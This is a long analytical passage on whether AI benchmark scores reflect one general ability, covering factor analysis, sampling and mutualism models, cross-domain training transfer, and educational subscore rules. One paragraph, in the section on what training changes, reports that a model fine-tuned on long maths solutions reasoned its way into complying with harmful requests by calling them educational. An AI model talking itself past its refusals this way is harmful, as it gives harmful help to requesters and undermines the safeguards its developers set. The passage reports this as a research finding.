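Ho and colleagues assume for simplicity that a single number captures a model's capabilities, though they say it cannot do so fully. The predicted scores explain 71% of the variance on average for benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% for those with more than 40. Some of the errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which requires understanding images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. The researchers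 consider this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind optimise their models for different things.

A model that is excellent in one field may therefore have a low general index. Epoch now also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Epoch's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155. Its mathematics results are what Epoch would expect from a model with a general index of 160, but its other results are weaker. Epoch rescales each separate index to match the general one, so the indices can't show whether models have improved faster in mathematics than in software engineering.

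### Correlations within and across subjects

Epoch also correlated 15 benchmarks with one another directly and found a median Spearman correlation of 0.73. It sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch's description of the analysis gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and swaps the last two medians in another, but Epoch's newsletter confirms the figures here.

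Two mathematics benchmarks thus agree only slightly more than a mathematics benchmark and a coding benchmark do. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, there is strong convergent evidence but little discriminant evidence. The difference of 0.11 may understate the true difference, because the benchmarks in "other" need not have anything in common, and including them probably lowers the median within categories. It is also imprecise, because some pairs of benchmarks share only five models, and with five models, swapping two neighbours in one ranking changes the correlation by at least 0.1.

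The index's correlations with the individual benchmarks range from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. High correlations are unsurprising because Epoch calculates the index from those same benchmarks.

### How release dates raise correlations

Developers improve their models on most tests every year, so two benchmarks can correlate strongly just because newer models score higher on both. Suppose scores on two benchmarks rise by 15 points a year, and the remaining differences between models have a standard deviation of 10 points on each benchmark and are uncorrelated across the two. If developers release models evenly over T years, the variance due to release date is 15² × T²/12. Over six years that is 675, compared with 100 from everything else, so the correlation is 675/775 = 0.87. Over one year it is 19, so the correlation is 19/119 = 0.16.

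*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) measured this effect in 19 models with results on five benchmarks: MMLU, MATH, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). Release date explained between 47% (GSM8K) and 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores. Release date alone would produce a correlation of √(0.47 × 0.72), or about 0.58, between those two benchmarks.

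Krakauer then subtracted a straight-line trend over time from each benchmark's scores. The remaining differences in GSM8K and GPQA Diamond still correlated at 0.47. The formula for partial correlations implies that the original correlation was about 0.76, so release date accounts for most of it. But across all five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell only from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations remained positive.

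Release date therefore exaggerates the common component in these data but does not fully explain it. Adjusting for release date with a straight line removes only steady progress, so some effect of time may remain. Like the adjustment for model size, this one could also remove real differences in ability.

### The second component: "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for further dimensions with a principal component analysis of benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounts for about half the variance, and all its weights are positive. Zhu's first component accounted for 79%, but from only twelve benchmarks. Epoch's set is more varied and includes tests of understanding videos and operating a computer.

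According to parallel analysis, the second component is borderline and the rest are consistent with noise. The second component has positive weights for tests of AI agents, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35). It has negative weights for VideoMME (−0.35), which tests video understanding, and for the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath (−0.26). The author showed these weights to a colleague, who said, "it's Claude". The five models that score highest on this component are all Claude models and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI, so the component could equally represent a contrast between two developers.

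Principal component analysis needs a complete table, so Epoch had to fill in the missing scores. For each one, it found the five most similar models that had taken the test and averaged their scores, giving more weight to closer matches. The index doesn't need this step because its formula can be fitted to the available scores alone.

Imputed scores can raise correlations because they contain only what the other scores predict. Suppose two benchmarks each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.5, and half the scores on one are missing at random. If each missing score is replaced with the best prediction from the other benchmark, the covariance stays at 0.5. But the predictions vary less than real scores would, so the variance of the completed benchmark falls to 0.625, and the correlation rises to 0.5/√0.625, or 0.63. Epoch's imputation may have enlarged the first component in a similar way.

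Imputation may also have enlarged the second component. If the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models, one good Claude result on an agent benchmark can be used to fill in missing scores for several other Claude models, and the analysis then counts it more than once. A stricter parallel analysis would make the same gaps in the random data and fill them in the same way, which would show how large a component imputation can produce by itself. Imputation cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Ho and colleagues did not fill in any scores and still found that Claude models were unusually strong at coding.

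### "Deep" and "contingent" explanations

Epoch describes two possible worlds in which one dimension would account for so much of the variance. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only increase that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers have to improve each one separately. They do so because customers want models that can do many things.

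AI history has examples of both. The Go program AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, as we would expect in the contingent world. Early large language models fit the deep world better, because training them to predict ordinary web text made them good at many language tasks that had previously required specialised systems.

Epoch says that benchmark scores would look the same in both worlds, to a first approximation. A small invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that two benchmarks each depend on 20 abilities and have none in common. Developers with larger budgets spend a little more on everything, so any two abilities correlate at just 0.1 across models. The correlation between the two benchmarks is then

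20 × 0.1 / (1 + 19 × 0.1) = 0.69

which is about the same as Epoch's median for benchmarks in different categories. The correlation between benchmarks is so much higher than the correlation between abilities because adding up 20 abilities averages out most of what is unique to each one, while the small effect of the budget accumulates.

Epoch considers Claudiness "a bit of evidence" for the contingent world. Anthropic focused on making its models good at agentic coding, and the models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. This counts against a strict version of the deep world, in which models can differ only in one ability, but it is compatible with a milder version, in which there is a strong general ability and a few weaker, more specific ones.

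Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data might be stronger evidence for the contingent world. But such training could also improve performance on other tasks, and then the spending would fit the deep world too.

Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual that developers could not have trained for, and checking whether the results correlate with the general component. But outsiders don't know what the training data contains, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could bias the choice of test. A more direct test would be to train a model on one kind of task and measure its performance on others.

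Which explanation is correct affects what we should expect from future models. If the contingent explanation is correct, developers would have to pay for every improvement on every benchmark. Models could still improve at nearly everything, but only as long as developers could afford it.

### Correlations without a general ability

Spearman's original explanation, from 1904, was that people's scores on different mental tests correlate because one general ability contributes to all of them. This resembles the deep world. His evidence included a pattern called a hierarchy, in which the columns of the correlation table are proportional to one another. Any set of tests with a single common factor produces this pattern, including the four tests in Revelle's example.

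Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, produced almost the same pattern with dice. Each die stood for a small, independent factor, and the score on a test was the total of the dice assigned to it. Two tests were correlated if they had dice in common:

correlation = dice in common / √(dice in test 1 × dice in test 2)

Two of Thomson's tests had 20 and 21 dice, with 5 in common, so their correlation was 5/√420, or 0.24.

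Thomson's ten tests used 145 dice in all, and no die counted towards more than five tests. He compared the resulting correlations with those from a second set of ten tests that did have a general factor, because 19 dice counted towards all of them. The two sets of correlations differed by only 0.016 on average. Thomson estimated that an experimenter would need to test more than a thousand people to tell them apart.

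Thomson and his students also threw the 145 dice 36 times, to represent a class of 36 boys. They applied Spearman's criterion, under which a value close to 1 indicated a general factor, and got an average of 1.04. Thomson concluded that Spearman's calculations could not distinguish general ability from overlapping factors, but he did not conclude that general ability did not exist.

Thomson had chosen the overlaps between the tests deliberately, but in later versions he left them to chance. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, sets out the mathematics. Suppose there are N independent elements, and that test 1 uses each of them with probability p₁ and test 2 with probability p₂. On average, the tests use p₁N and p₂N elements and have p₁p₂N in common, so their correlation is

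p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂)

Four tests that use 81%, 64%, 49% and 36% of the elements would have exactly the correlations in Revelle's table. For example, the first two would correlate at √(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.72. These shares are the squares of the loadings on Revelle's single factor.

For AI models, the elements could be facts, techniques or kinds of training example that developers add separately. Thomson's model is then a second way that scores could become correlated in the contingent world. Richer developers wouldn't have to spend more on everything, because scores can correlate even if having one element doesn't make a model more likely to have another. But the overlap between benchmarks would have to be very large. If two benchmarks each use the same share of the elements, their correlation equals that share, so each would have to use 73% of all the elements to produce Epoch's median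 correlation of 0.73. A smaller overlap combined with differences in budget seems more plausible.

Tredoux argues that Thomson's model still relies on general ability. If any element can contribute to any test, each element is already a small piece of general ability, and the correlations follow from that assumption, not from chance. The objection also weakens the distinction between Epoch's two worlds. If developers added thousands of separate elements that each helped with most tasks, the result would be hard to distinguish from a single ability.

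*Measuring mental capacity* compares the models of Spearman and Thomson and concludes that they are statistically indistinguishable, even though they imply very different views of how the brain works. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) agrees that correlations cannot separate them but tentatively suggests looking at the scores themselves. Without noise, people's results on many tests would be confined to a few dimensions if a few factors determined all the scores, but not if many independent elements did. Applying this to real scores would require some way to separate noise from the smaller dimensions.

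### Abilities that help one another grow

A third explanation is mutualism. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues proposed in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006) that mental abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because they help one another develop. For example, a better short-term memory helps a child learn better strategies, which in turn make memory more efficient. This explanation requires neither a general ability nor overlapping tests.

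In their model, each ability grows towards a limit and gets a boost from the others. When growth stops, the level of each ability is

level = own limit + Σ (strength of help × level of each other ability)

Suppose there are only two abilities, and that each contributes half its level to the other. Solving the two equations together gives

level 1 = (limit 1 + 0.5 × limit 2) / 0.75

level 2 = (limit 2 + 0.5 × limit 1) / 0.75

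If the limits are independent and equally variable, the two levels correlate at (0.5 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. When there are many abilities, much weaker links can still produce substantial correlations. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities, independent limits and a strength of 0.05 for every link. The abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted the data well. This version of mutualism predicts the same correlations as a one-factor model with equal loadings.

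Although all three explanations can produce the same correlations at one point in time, they make different predictions about other evidence.

| Explanation | Why scores correlate | What it predicts that the others do not |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | One ability contributes to every test | A single measurable quantity should lie behind all the scores |
| Sampling | Tests use overlapping sets of independent elements | Tests narrow enough to have no elements in common should not correlate |
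| Mutualism | Abilities help one another grow | Strength in one ability should lead to larger later gains in others, and correlations should increase during development |

The evidence from people does not clearly favour any of the three explanations. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, note that after a century of research, psychologists still do not agree on what general ability is. They also describe two problems for the sampling explanation. Some very narrow tests are strongly related to the general factor. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards are often only modestly correlated, even though the two tasks obviously have a lot in common. They add that these findings may not be robust, and that more than one explanation could be right.

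The evidence for mutualism is mixed. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* followed people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) used data from 5,200 people to test whether the general factor becomes stronger with age. It found only a slight increase between the ages of 2.5 and 10, and much of that seemed to come from differences in the number of tests given to each age group.

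For AI models, mutualism would mean that learning to code makes later training in mathematics more effective. Scores from finished models cannot show this, but developers could look for it by testing the same models repeatedly during training.

### Has the common component become weaker?

If developers have begun to specialise, the common component should have become weaker over time. Krakauer argues that this has happened. He divided models into four periods and analysed each separately, using MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval.

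| Period | Models | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

In Krakauer's interpretation, the common component was strongest when all developers took the same approach, training ever larger models on more text, and it weakened as they adopted different designs and began to train models to reason at length before answering.

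The last period has too few models to support this. The average correlation between benchmarks in that period is 0.43, and a single correlation of that size calculated from four models has an approximate 95% confidence interval of −0.91 to 0.98. If four models took four unrelated benchmarks, the first component would be about 60% on average, close to the reported 64%.

Krakauer also reports a second component of size 1.88 for this period, above the Kaiser rule's threshold of 1. But the published sizes seem to add up to 5.33 instead of 4, the correct total for four benchmarks. On the correct scale, the second component is about 1.41. Four models can produce at most three components, with an average size of 1.33, so passing the threshold is weak evidence of a second dimension. Krakauer says the change cannot be confirmed statistically and calls the second dimension only suggestive.

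There is slightly more data for the decline between the second and third periods. With GPQA Diamond added and seven models in each period, the first component's share of the variance falls from 92% to 77%, which corresponds to a drop in the average correlation from about 0.90 to 0.71. For a single pair of benchmarks, that difference is only 0.8 standard errors. Averaging ten pairs reduces the error less than it would if the pairs were independent, because all ten use the same seven models.

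Krakauer argues that the drop must reflect real differences between models, since there is hardly any trend within six months. But the second period lasted 13 months, and a longer period allows larger differences between old and new models, which raise correlations. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, so ceiling effects may have lowered the later correlations. Either could have contributed to the decline even if models had not become more specialised.

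Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation comes from what remains after removing the first component. Among all 19 models, seven of the ten remaining correlations between benchmarks are negative, and the average is −0.24. He takes negative correlations as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another. However, removing the first component would make the average negative even if models made no such trade-off. Its weights are nearly equal for the five benchmarks, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to roughly zero. If the five remainders also vary by similar amounts, their average correlation must be about −1/4, very close to the −0.24 he found.

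The individual pairs are more informative than the average. After the first component is removed, MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlate at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53. The same two pairs have the highest correlations when Krakauer removes release date instead. This suggests that harder scientific and mathematical reasoning differs somewhat from simpler step-by-step tasks. But this grouping may depend on which models are included, because the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond falls from 0.92 in the second period to 0.13 in the third.

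The results support a strong common component in both the second and third periods, because in each it is larger than chance would produce. They don't yet show that it has weakened.

### Adding people to the scale

Scores from AI models alone cannot separate two abilities that always improve together in those models. Suppose that four models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on visual puzzles, and each gets the same score on science questions as on the puzzles. The correlation is 1, and one number gives both of a model's scores. Now add two people, who score 90 and 100 on the puzzles but only 20 and 40 on the science questions. The correlation falls to 0.25, and one number can no longer give both scores for everyone, even though the tests and the models have not changed.

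Most people solve nearly all the visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI benchmark but do little better than guessing on GPQA. Many AI models do well on GPQA and badly on the puzzles, so no single index can rank both people and models correctly on both tests.

In 2026, researchers extended Epoch's index to deal with this. They added nine groups of people, from average humans to committees of experts, and gave every group and every AI model four ability scores instead of one. They named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most exclusively.

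| Ability | Examples of benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other visual puzzles |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro and other long tasks |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other older tests |

As of August 2026, the best AI models were ahead of every group of people in scientific knowledge and reasoning. In fluid intelligence, they had probably overtaken average humans but were still behind experts. The four-ability version predicted held-out scores much better than a single index.

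The four abilities depend partly on assumptions, because only 6% of the possible scores were available. When the researchers fitted the model without extra assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of abilities. They therefore assumed that experts are at least as good as non-experts at everything, and that new models tend to be better than earlier ones in the same family. The runs then produced the same four abilities, but four of the ten runs still placed the groups of people differently.

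Legacy question answering may reflect when developers ran the tests more than it reflects a skill. Nobody had tested current frontier models on the benchmarks that most clearly define it, so people's apparent lead in this ability is only over older models.

Fluid intelligence, too, may partly describe how people differ from AI models rather than how the models differ from one another. People see the ARC-AGI puzzles as pictures, while language models often receive them as text, so some of the gap between them could be a method effect. The number of abilities worth reporting therefore depends on the comparison. One index may be enough to rank AI models by overall capability, but it would mislead someone deciding whether a model or a person is better suited to a particular job.

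## Training on one kind of task and measuring the others

Two abilities may improve together across finished models because they are one ability or because developers work on both, and scores alone can't distinguish these explanations. Researchers can help to distinguish them by training a model further on one category of task and testing it on the others before and after. Its size and base model stay the same, so neither can account for a change in its scores. If two categories depend on the same skill, training that improves the skill should raise both scores. If only one score rises, one skill can improve without the other, however strongly they correlate across models.

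### Four combinations

Researchers call an improvement outside the training category transfer. It can occur with or without a high correlation between the categories.

| | Training on A also improves B | Training on A leaves B unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| High correlation | A and B may share a skill, or the training taught something useful on any test | The skills can come apart, and something else, such as model size or budget, makes the scores rise together |
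| Low correlation | Noise or a narrow choice of models may hide a shared skill, or the training taught something that most finished models already know | The best evidence for separate skills, if both tests are reliable and the training did improve A |

Two categories' scores can correlate weakly across models even when training on one category raises scores in the other. This can happen because nearly all finished models can put an answer in the requested form, so that ability adds little to the correlations between category scores. A base model, which has learned only to continue text, often can't. Training on almost any kind of task may teach it to do so, which would raise its scores in every category.

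Two tests can require the same skill even if training on one doesn't improve scores on the other. For example, physics problems require both algebra and knowledge of physics. If training on them added only knowledge of physics, algebra scores would not change, even though both tests require algebra.

### Six domains

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest early experiment, in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. Their dataset, Guru, has 92,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, tables and simulation (predicting a program's output or input without running it). They trained the base models Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time, and on all six domains together.

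They used reinforcement learning (RL). The model writes 16 answers to each problem, and a checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like those that earned above-average rewards.

Scores in mathematics, code and science improved whichever domain the model trained on. Scores in logic, simulation and tables improved substantially only with training on their own problems, although the larger model showed some transfer to tables. Within mathematics and code, transfer helped much more on easier tests than on harder ones, such as the AIME competition and LiveCodeBench.

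Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that the base models had already seen a lot of mathematics, code and science, so any RL could bring out those abilities, while the other domains required new learning. They did not measure how much of each domain the original training data contained, so this remains a hypothesis. Their results may also slightly exaggerate transfer, because for each run they reported the version of the model with the best average across 13 tests, most of them outside the training domain.

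Whether training on mathematics transfers to code may depend on the difficulty of the mathematics problems. Replacing a mixed set of problems with mostly hard ones raised the 7B model's AIME score from 15.8% to 21.7% but lowered its score on the coding test HumanEval from 82.3% to 73.1%.

### Transfer that runs one way

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with 5,000 problems per domain. The table shows the change in percentage points from the first step of training to the last. The logic test consists of puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie.

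| Trained on | Mathematics (MATH500) | Science (GPQA) | Logic | Other puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Other puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on logic raised mathematics scores almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics raised logic scores only a little. If the two categories shared a single skill, training on either should improve the other. It is more likely that the model could already do much of the mathematics and that any of the four kinds of training made its scores reflect this. Training on puzzles produced 18.2 of the 25.7 points gained in mathematics, so at most 7.5 points required training on mathematics problems.

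Training on mathematics or logic may have taught the model to give answers that the grader could recognise. The science questions, from GPQA, have four options, so guessing would score 25%, yet the untrained model scored only 8% to 11%. It must often have failed to give a recognisable answer. It scored 19.6% after training on mathematics and 21.5% after training on logic. Both scores are still below guessing, so these gains of 9 and 13 points are no evidence that the model became better at science.

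Logic and the other puzzles provide the best evidence of separate skills in these results. Training on either improved its own test far more than the other, whereas a general improvement in answering questions would have raised both scores. A benchmark could easily have grouped both under "logical reasoning". But the logic set contains only knights-and-knaves puzzles, so the model may have learned a method for solving those rather than logic in general.

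Further training can also damage a skill the model learned earlier. A model that Yang and colleagues trained on science scored 38.3% on GPQA, but additional training on mathematics lowered its score to 25.4%. Training on mathematics first and science second gave a score of 40.8%.

Other work from 2026 also finds that transfer is often lopsided, though not always in the same direction. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) finds that RL on chat requests, with another model judging the replies, improves mathematics and code nearly as much as RL on mathematics does, but that improving open-ended replies requires such a judge. *ROSS* (2026) retrains models on a selection of their own answers. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, training on more mathematics improved every code and instruction-following score measured, while training on more code left mathematics scores about the same.

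*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports nearly the opposite of Yang and colleagues' pattern. Training on mathematics helps every other domain, but training on other domains either has no effect on mathematics or slightly harms it. The comparison uses statistical bounds on accuracy, which may explain some of the disagreement. Even so, the disagreement is a reason not to treat the direction of transfer as a fixed fact about the two skills.

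### Imitation and reinforcement

The training method matters as much as the subject. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learned to reproduce solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. In reinforcement learning (RL), it wrote its own solutions and received a reward for correct final answers.

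| Test | Base model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
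| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Mathematics scores rose by about the same amount with SFT and RL, but code scores fell by 8 points with SFT and rose by 11 with RL. Which column this pair of categories belongs in, in the table of four combinations, therefore depends on the training method. Separate skills can't fully explain the fall in code, since the RL model improved at both.

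Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each method disturbs the rest of the model. On a prompt asking for a resignation email, RL changed the rank of 14 words or word fragments in the model's predictions, and SFT changed 158. Many of those 158 are typical of worked solutions, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively".

Some of the SFT model's losses may be failures to answer in the expected form. HaluEval asks for a choice between two answers, so the model's score of 2.3% is far worse than guessing. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model on similar solutions, and its HaluEval score rose from 54.7% to 72.8%.

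Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index that divides the average relative gain outside mathematics by the average relative gain in mathematics. Rises from 10% to 20% and from 40% to 80% both count as a relative gain of 1, so a test with a very low starting score can dominate the average. For the RL model, the published scores give an index of about 84% on the four other reasoning tests, close to the 79.6% reported. Without ACPBench, on which the base model scored 10.7%, the index would be 15%.

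The researchers also calculated the index for existing models. On tests that need little reasoning, all nine SFT models had got worse, while five of the six RL models had improved. But seven of the nine SFT models started from models already tuned to follow instructions, while all six RL models started from base models, which had less ability to lose. The controlled experiment avoids this problem.

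### How the 2025 findings have held up

Ren, Wang and colleagues first reproduced the weak transfer from SFT by training on 20,480 mathematics solutions for one pass. They then continued for eight passes. Scores outside mathematics often fell at first, then rose above the base model's. By the end, Qwen3-14B-Base had improved from 37.5% to 55.1% on LiveCodeBench, from 44.1% to 63.3% on GPQA-Diamond, and from 64.2% to 68.9% on IFEval.

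In their own comparison on the same problems, SFT did better than RL on all five reasoning tests, although they did not give the two methods equal computing power. So the claim that SFT on mathematics doesn't transfer was partly a result of stopping training early. Even with longer training, though, a 1.7-billion-parameter version gained little or got worse on every test, including mathematics.

The advantage of RL has not held in every case either. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on Huan and colleagues' mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other declined. SFT lowered Gemma's scores on everything outside mathematics. The solutions used for SFT came from a Qwen model, so they probably suited Qwen better than Gemma.

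A transfer result applies to a particular pair of tasks, training method, length of training and base model. A general claim about the two skills would need similar results across several base models, and so far the results often differ.

### What the training actually changes

If training for one test raises scores on another, the two have something in common, but it may not be the skill either test is named for. Ren, Wang and colleagues trained models on worked solutions to Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The game involves no mathematics beyond basic arithmetic, yet this training raised Qwen3-14B-Base's score on AIME from 14.7% to 41.7%. Training on real mathematics solutions without the exploratory reasoning that led to them raised it to only 17.0%.

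The game's solutions are full of trial and error, backtracking and checking. These habits help with competition mathematics and could reasonably count as a shared skill, distinct from mathematics itself. The base model also has to know enough for the habits to be useful. InternLM2.5-20B, which started at 1.7% on AIME, reached only 2.3% after the same training.

Longer answers alone don't explain the gains. In the Guru experiments, answers became longer during training on mathematics and science but shorter on code, logic and tables. Ren, Wang and colleagues found that the longest answers tended to coincide with the worst scores.

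RL may also make a model choose a suitable method more often without teaching it a new one. Cheng, Huang and colleagues collected 16 of the base model's solutions to a problem about finding the closest pair of numbers in a list, and these solutions used three methods. After RL on mathematics, all 16 solutions used one of those three. Across 240 questions, the average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the solutions after RL used a method absent from the base model's 16 attempts, though the base model might have used that method if given more attempts.

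Their theory shows how such a change can help one task and harm another. Suppose a model tries algebra 50% of the time, systematic search 30% and spotting a pattern 20%. If algebra and search both work on the training problems, RL adds no new method but eventually removes pattern-spotting, keeping algebra and search in the same proportion, at 62.5% and 37.5%. The success rate then rises from 30% to 37.5% on a similar task that only search can solve, and falls from 20% to zero on one that only pattern-spotting can solve.

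A habit learned on one task can affect behavior on others that don't seem to share a skill with it. After training on long mathematics solutions, Qwen3-14B-Base became more likely to comply with harmful requests. It reasoned its way into helping, for instance by calling the answer educational, in 67.3% of its replies to these requests, up from 6.3% before the training. Ren, Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to persist through obstacles and treated its own refusal as an obstacle.

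When a model improves on tasks it wasn't trained on, the hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that it learned to format its answers better. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to find counterexamples to false theorems, and the model's score on MATH-500 rose from 13% to 65%. The paper argues that this is real transfer because the training included none of the test's answer formats. But 13% is suspiciously low, since Yang and colleagues measured 36% to 42% for an untrained model of the same size. Much of the increase could come from the model learning to finish with a clear answer in any format.

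Cheng, Hao and colleagues tried to rule this out by training until scores levelled off, so that every model had time to learn the format. That makes the trained models comparable with one another, but their gain over the untrained model still includes any improvement from learning the format. A better baseline would be a model trained only to put its answers in the right format.

### A causal order from leaderboard scores

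Training experiments are expensive, so Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues tried to infer which abilities affect which from existing Open LLM Leaderboard scores (*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, 2025). They analysed the fine-tuned versions of each base model separately. This removes differences between base models, which had inflated the leaderboard's correlations.

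A correlation is the same in both directions, but the full pattern of scores can show which of two abilities affects the other if analysts can separate the effects of different kinds of training. Suppose that following instructions helps with mathematics, but not the reverse. Models with extra instruction training will then score higher on both tests, while models with extra mathematics training will score higher only in mathematics.

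The method assumes that a few hidden abilities produce the benchmark scores through the same linear formula for every base model. It also assumes that the abilities influence one another in a fixed order, without loops. Finally, each ability must have its own source of variation that is roughly independent of the others and not bell-shaped. If the sources were bell-shaped, either direction of influence between two abilities would fit the data equally well.

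Among three abilities, Jin and colleagues found that general problem-solving affects instruction following, which in turn affects mathematics. The result covers Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, which they chose from the eight most common base models partly because these four fitted a shared structure well. The first link is fragile. According to their blog post, adding two more base models turned general problem-solving into a trade-off between reasoning and instruction following, but the link from instruction following to mathematics remained.

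The most doubtful assumption is that training on one kind of task is independent of training on the others. Developers who tune a model to follow instructions often include mathematics problems in the same data, so mathematics scores would rise along with instruction-following scores even if neither ability affected the other.

Jin and colleagues therefore tested the second link directly, by fine-tuning models on about 500 examples from IFEval.

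| Model | IFEval before and after | MATH before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12% → 50% | 5% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% → 50% | 23% → 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% → 55% | 29% → 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% → 63% | 13% → 12% |

Mathematics scores improved only in the two Qwen models, although IFEval scores rose much more in the other two. The models trained on examples from IFEval itself, so their gains on it may not extend to other instructions.

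The experiment provides modest support for the link in Qwen models and none in Llama-3-8B. Jin and colleagues point out that some of the improvement in mathematics may come from following the test's instructions better, such as those on how to present an answer.

The proposed order also predicts that improving mathematics alone should leave instruction following unchanged. Huan and colleagues' RL model fits this prediction, with an IFEval score of 69.2% before training and 70.0% after. Their SFT model does not fit, since its score fell to 42.3%, but training it to imitate long solutions changed much more than its mathematics. A proper test would require training that improves only mathematics, and Jin and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to do that.

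## Educational subscores: rules for reporting or merging categories

Training experiments can help show whether two categories share a skill, but a benchmark's makers have to choose which scores to publish before anyone has run those experiments. Publishers of educational tests have faced the same choice for decades. Candidates and teachers want a score for each topic, called a subscore, to see what needs more work. But scores on different topics usually correlate strongly, and each topic has only a fraction of the questions, so a low subscore may be mostly due to chance.

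Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, used an American exam for prospective primary school teachers to demonstrate the problem. They divided its 30 mathematics and 30 science questions into three short forms of similar difficulty, with ten questions per subject on each. On the first form, 373 candidates scored 5 in mathematics and 7 in science, which looks like a weakness in mathematics. On the second form, only 49% of these candidates did better in science than in mathematics.

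Candidates' science scores on the first form correlated at 0.42 with their science scores on the second form and at 0.50 with their total scores on it. The total was the better predictor partly because it was based on twice as many questions as the science score.

### Haberman's rule

Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, gives a rule for deciding whether a subscore adds value beyond the total score. A publisher can estimate a candidate's true subscore, which is free of chance error, from either the observed subscore or the observed total. The subscore has added value if the observed subscore gives the better estimate.

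The best linear prediction explains a share of variance equal to the squared correlation between the predictor and what it predicts. When an observed subscore predicts the true subscore, that squared correlation is the subscore's reliability.

The observed total is related to the true subscore through the true total. Since chance errors are unrelated to true scores, the correlation between the true subscore and the observed total is a product. It equals the correlation between the true subscore and the true total, multiplied by the correlation between the true total and the observed total. Squaring this product gives the share of variance that the total explains. A subscore therefore has added value if

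reliability of subscore > (true correlation of subscore and total)² × reliability of total

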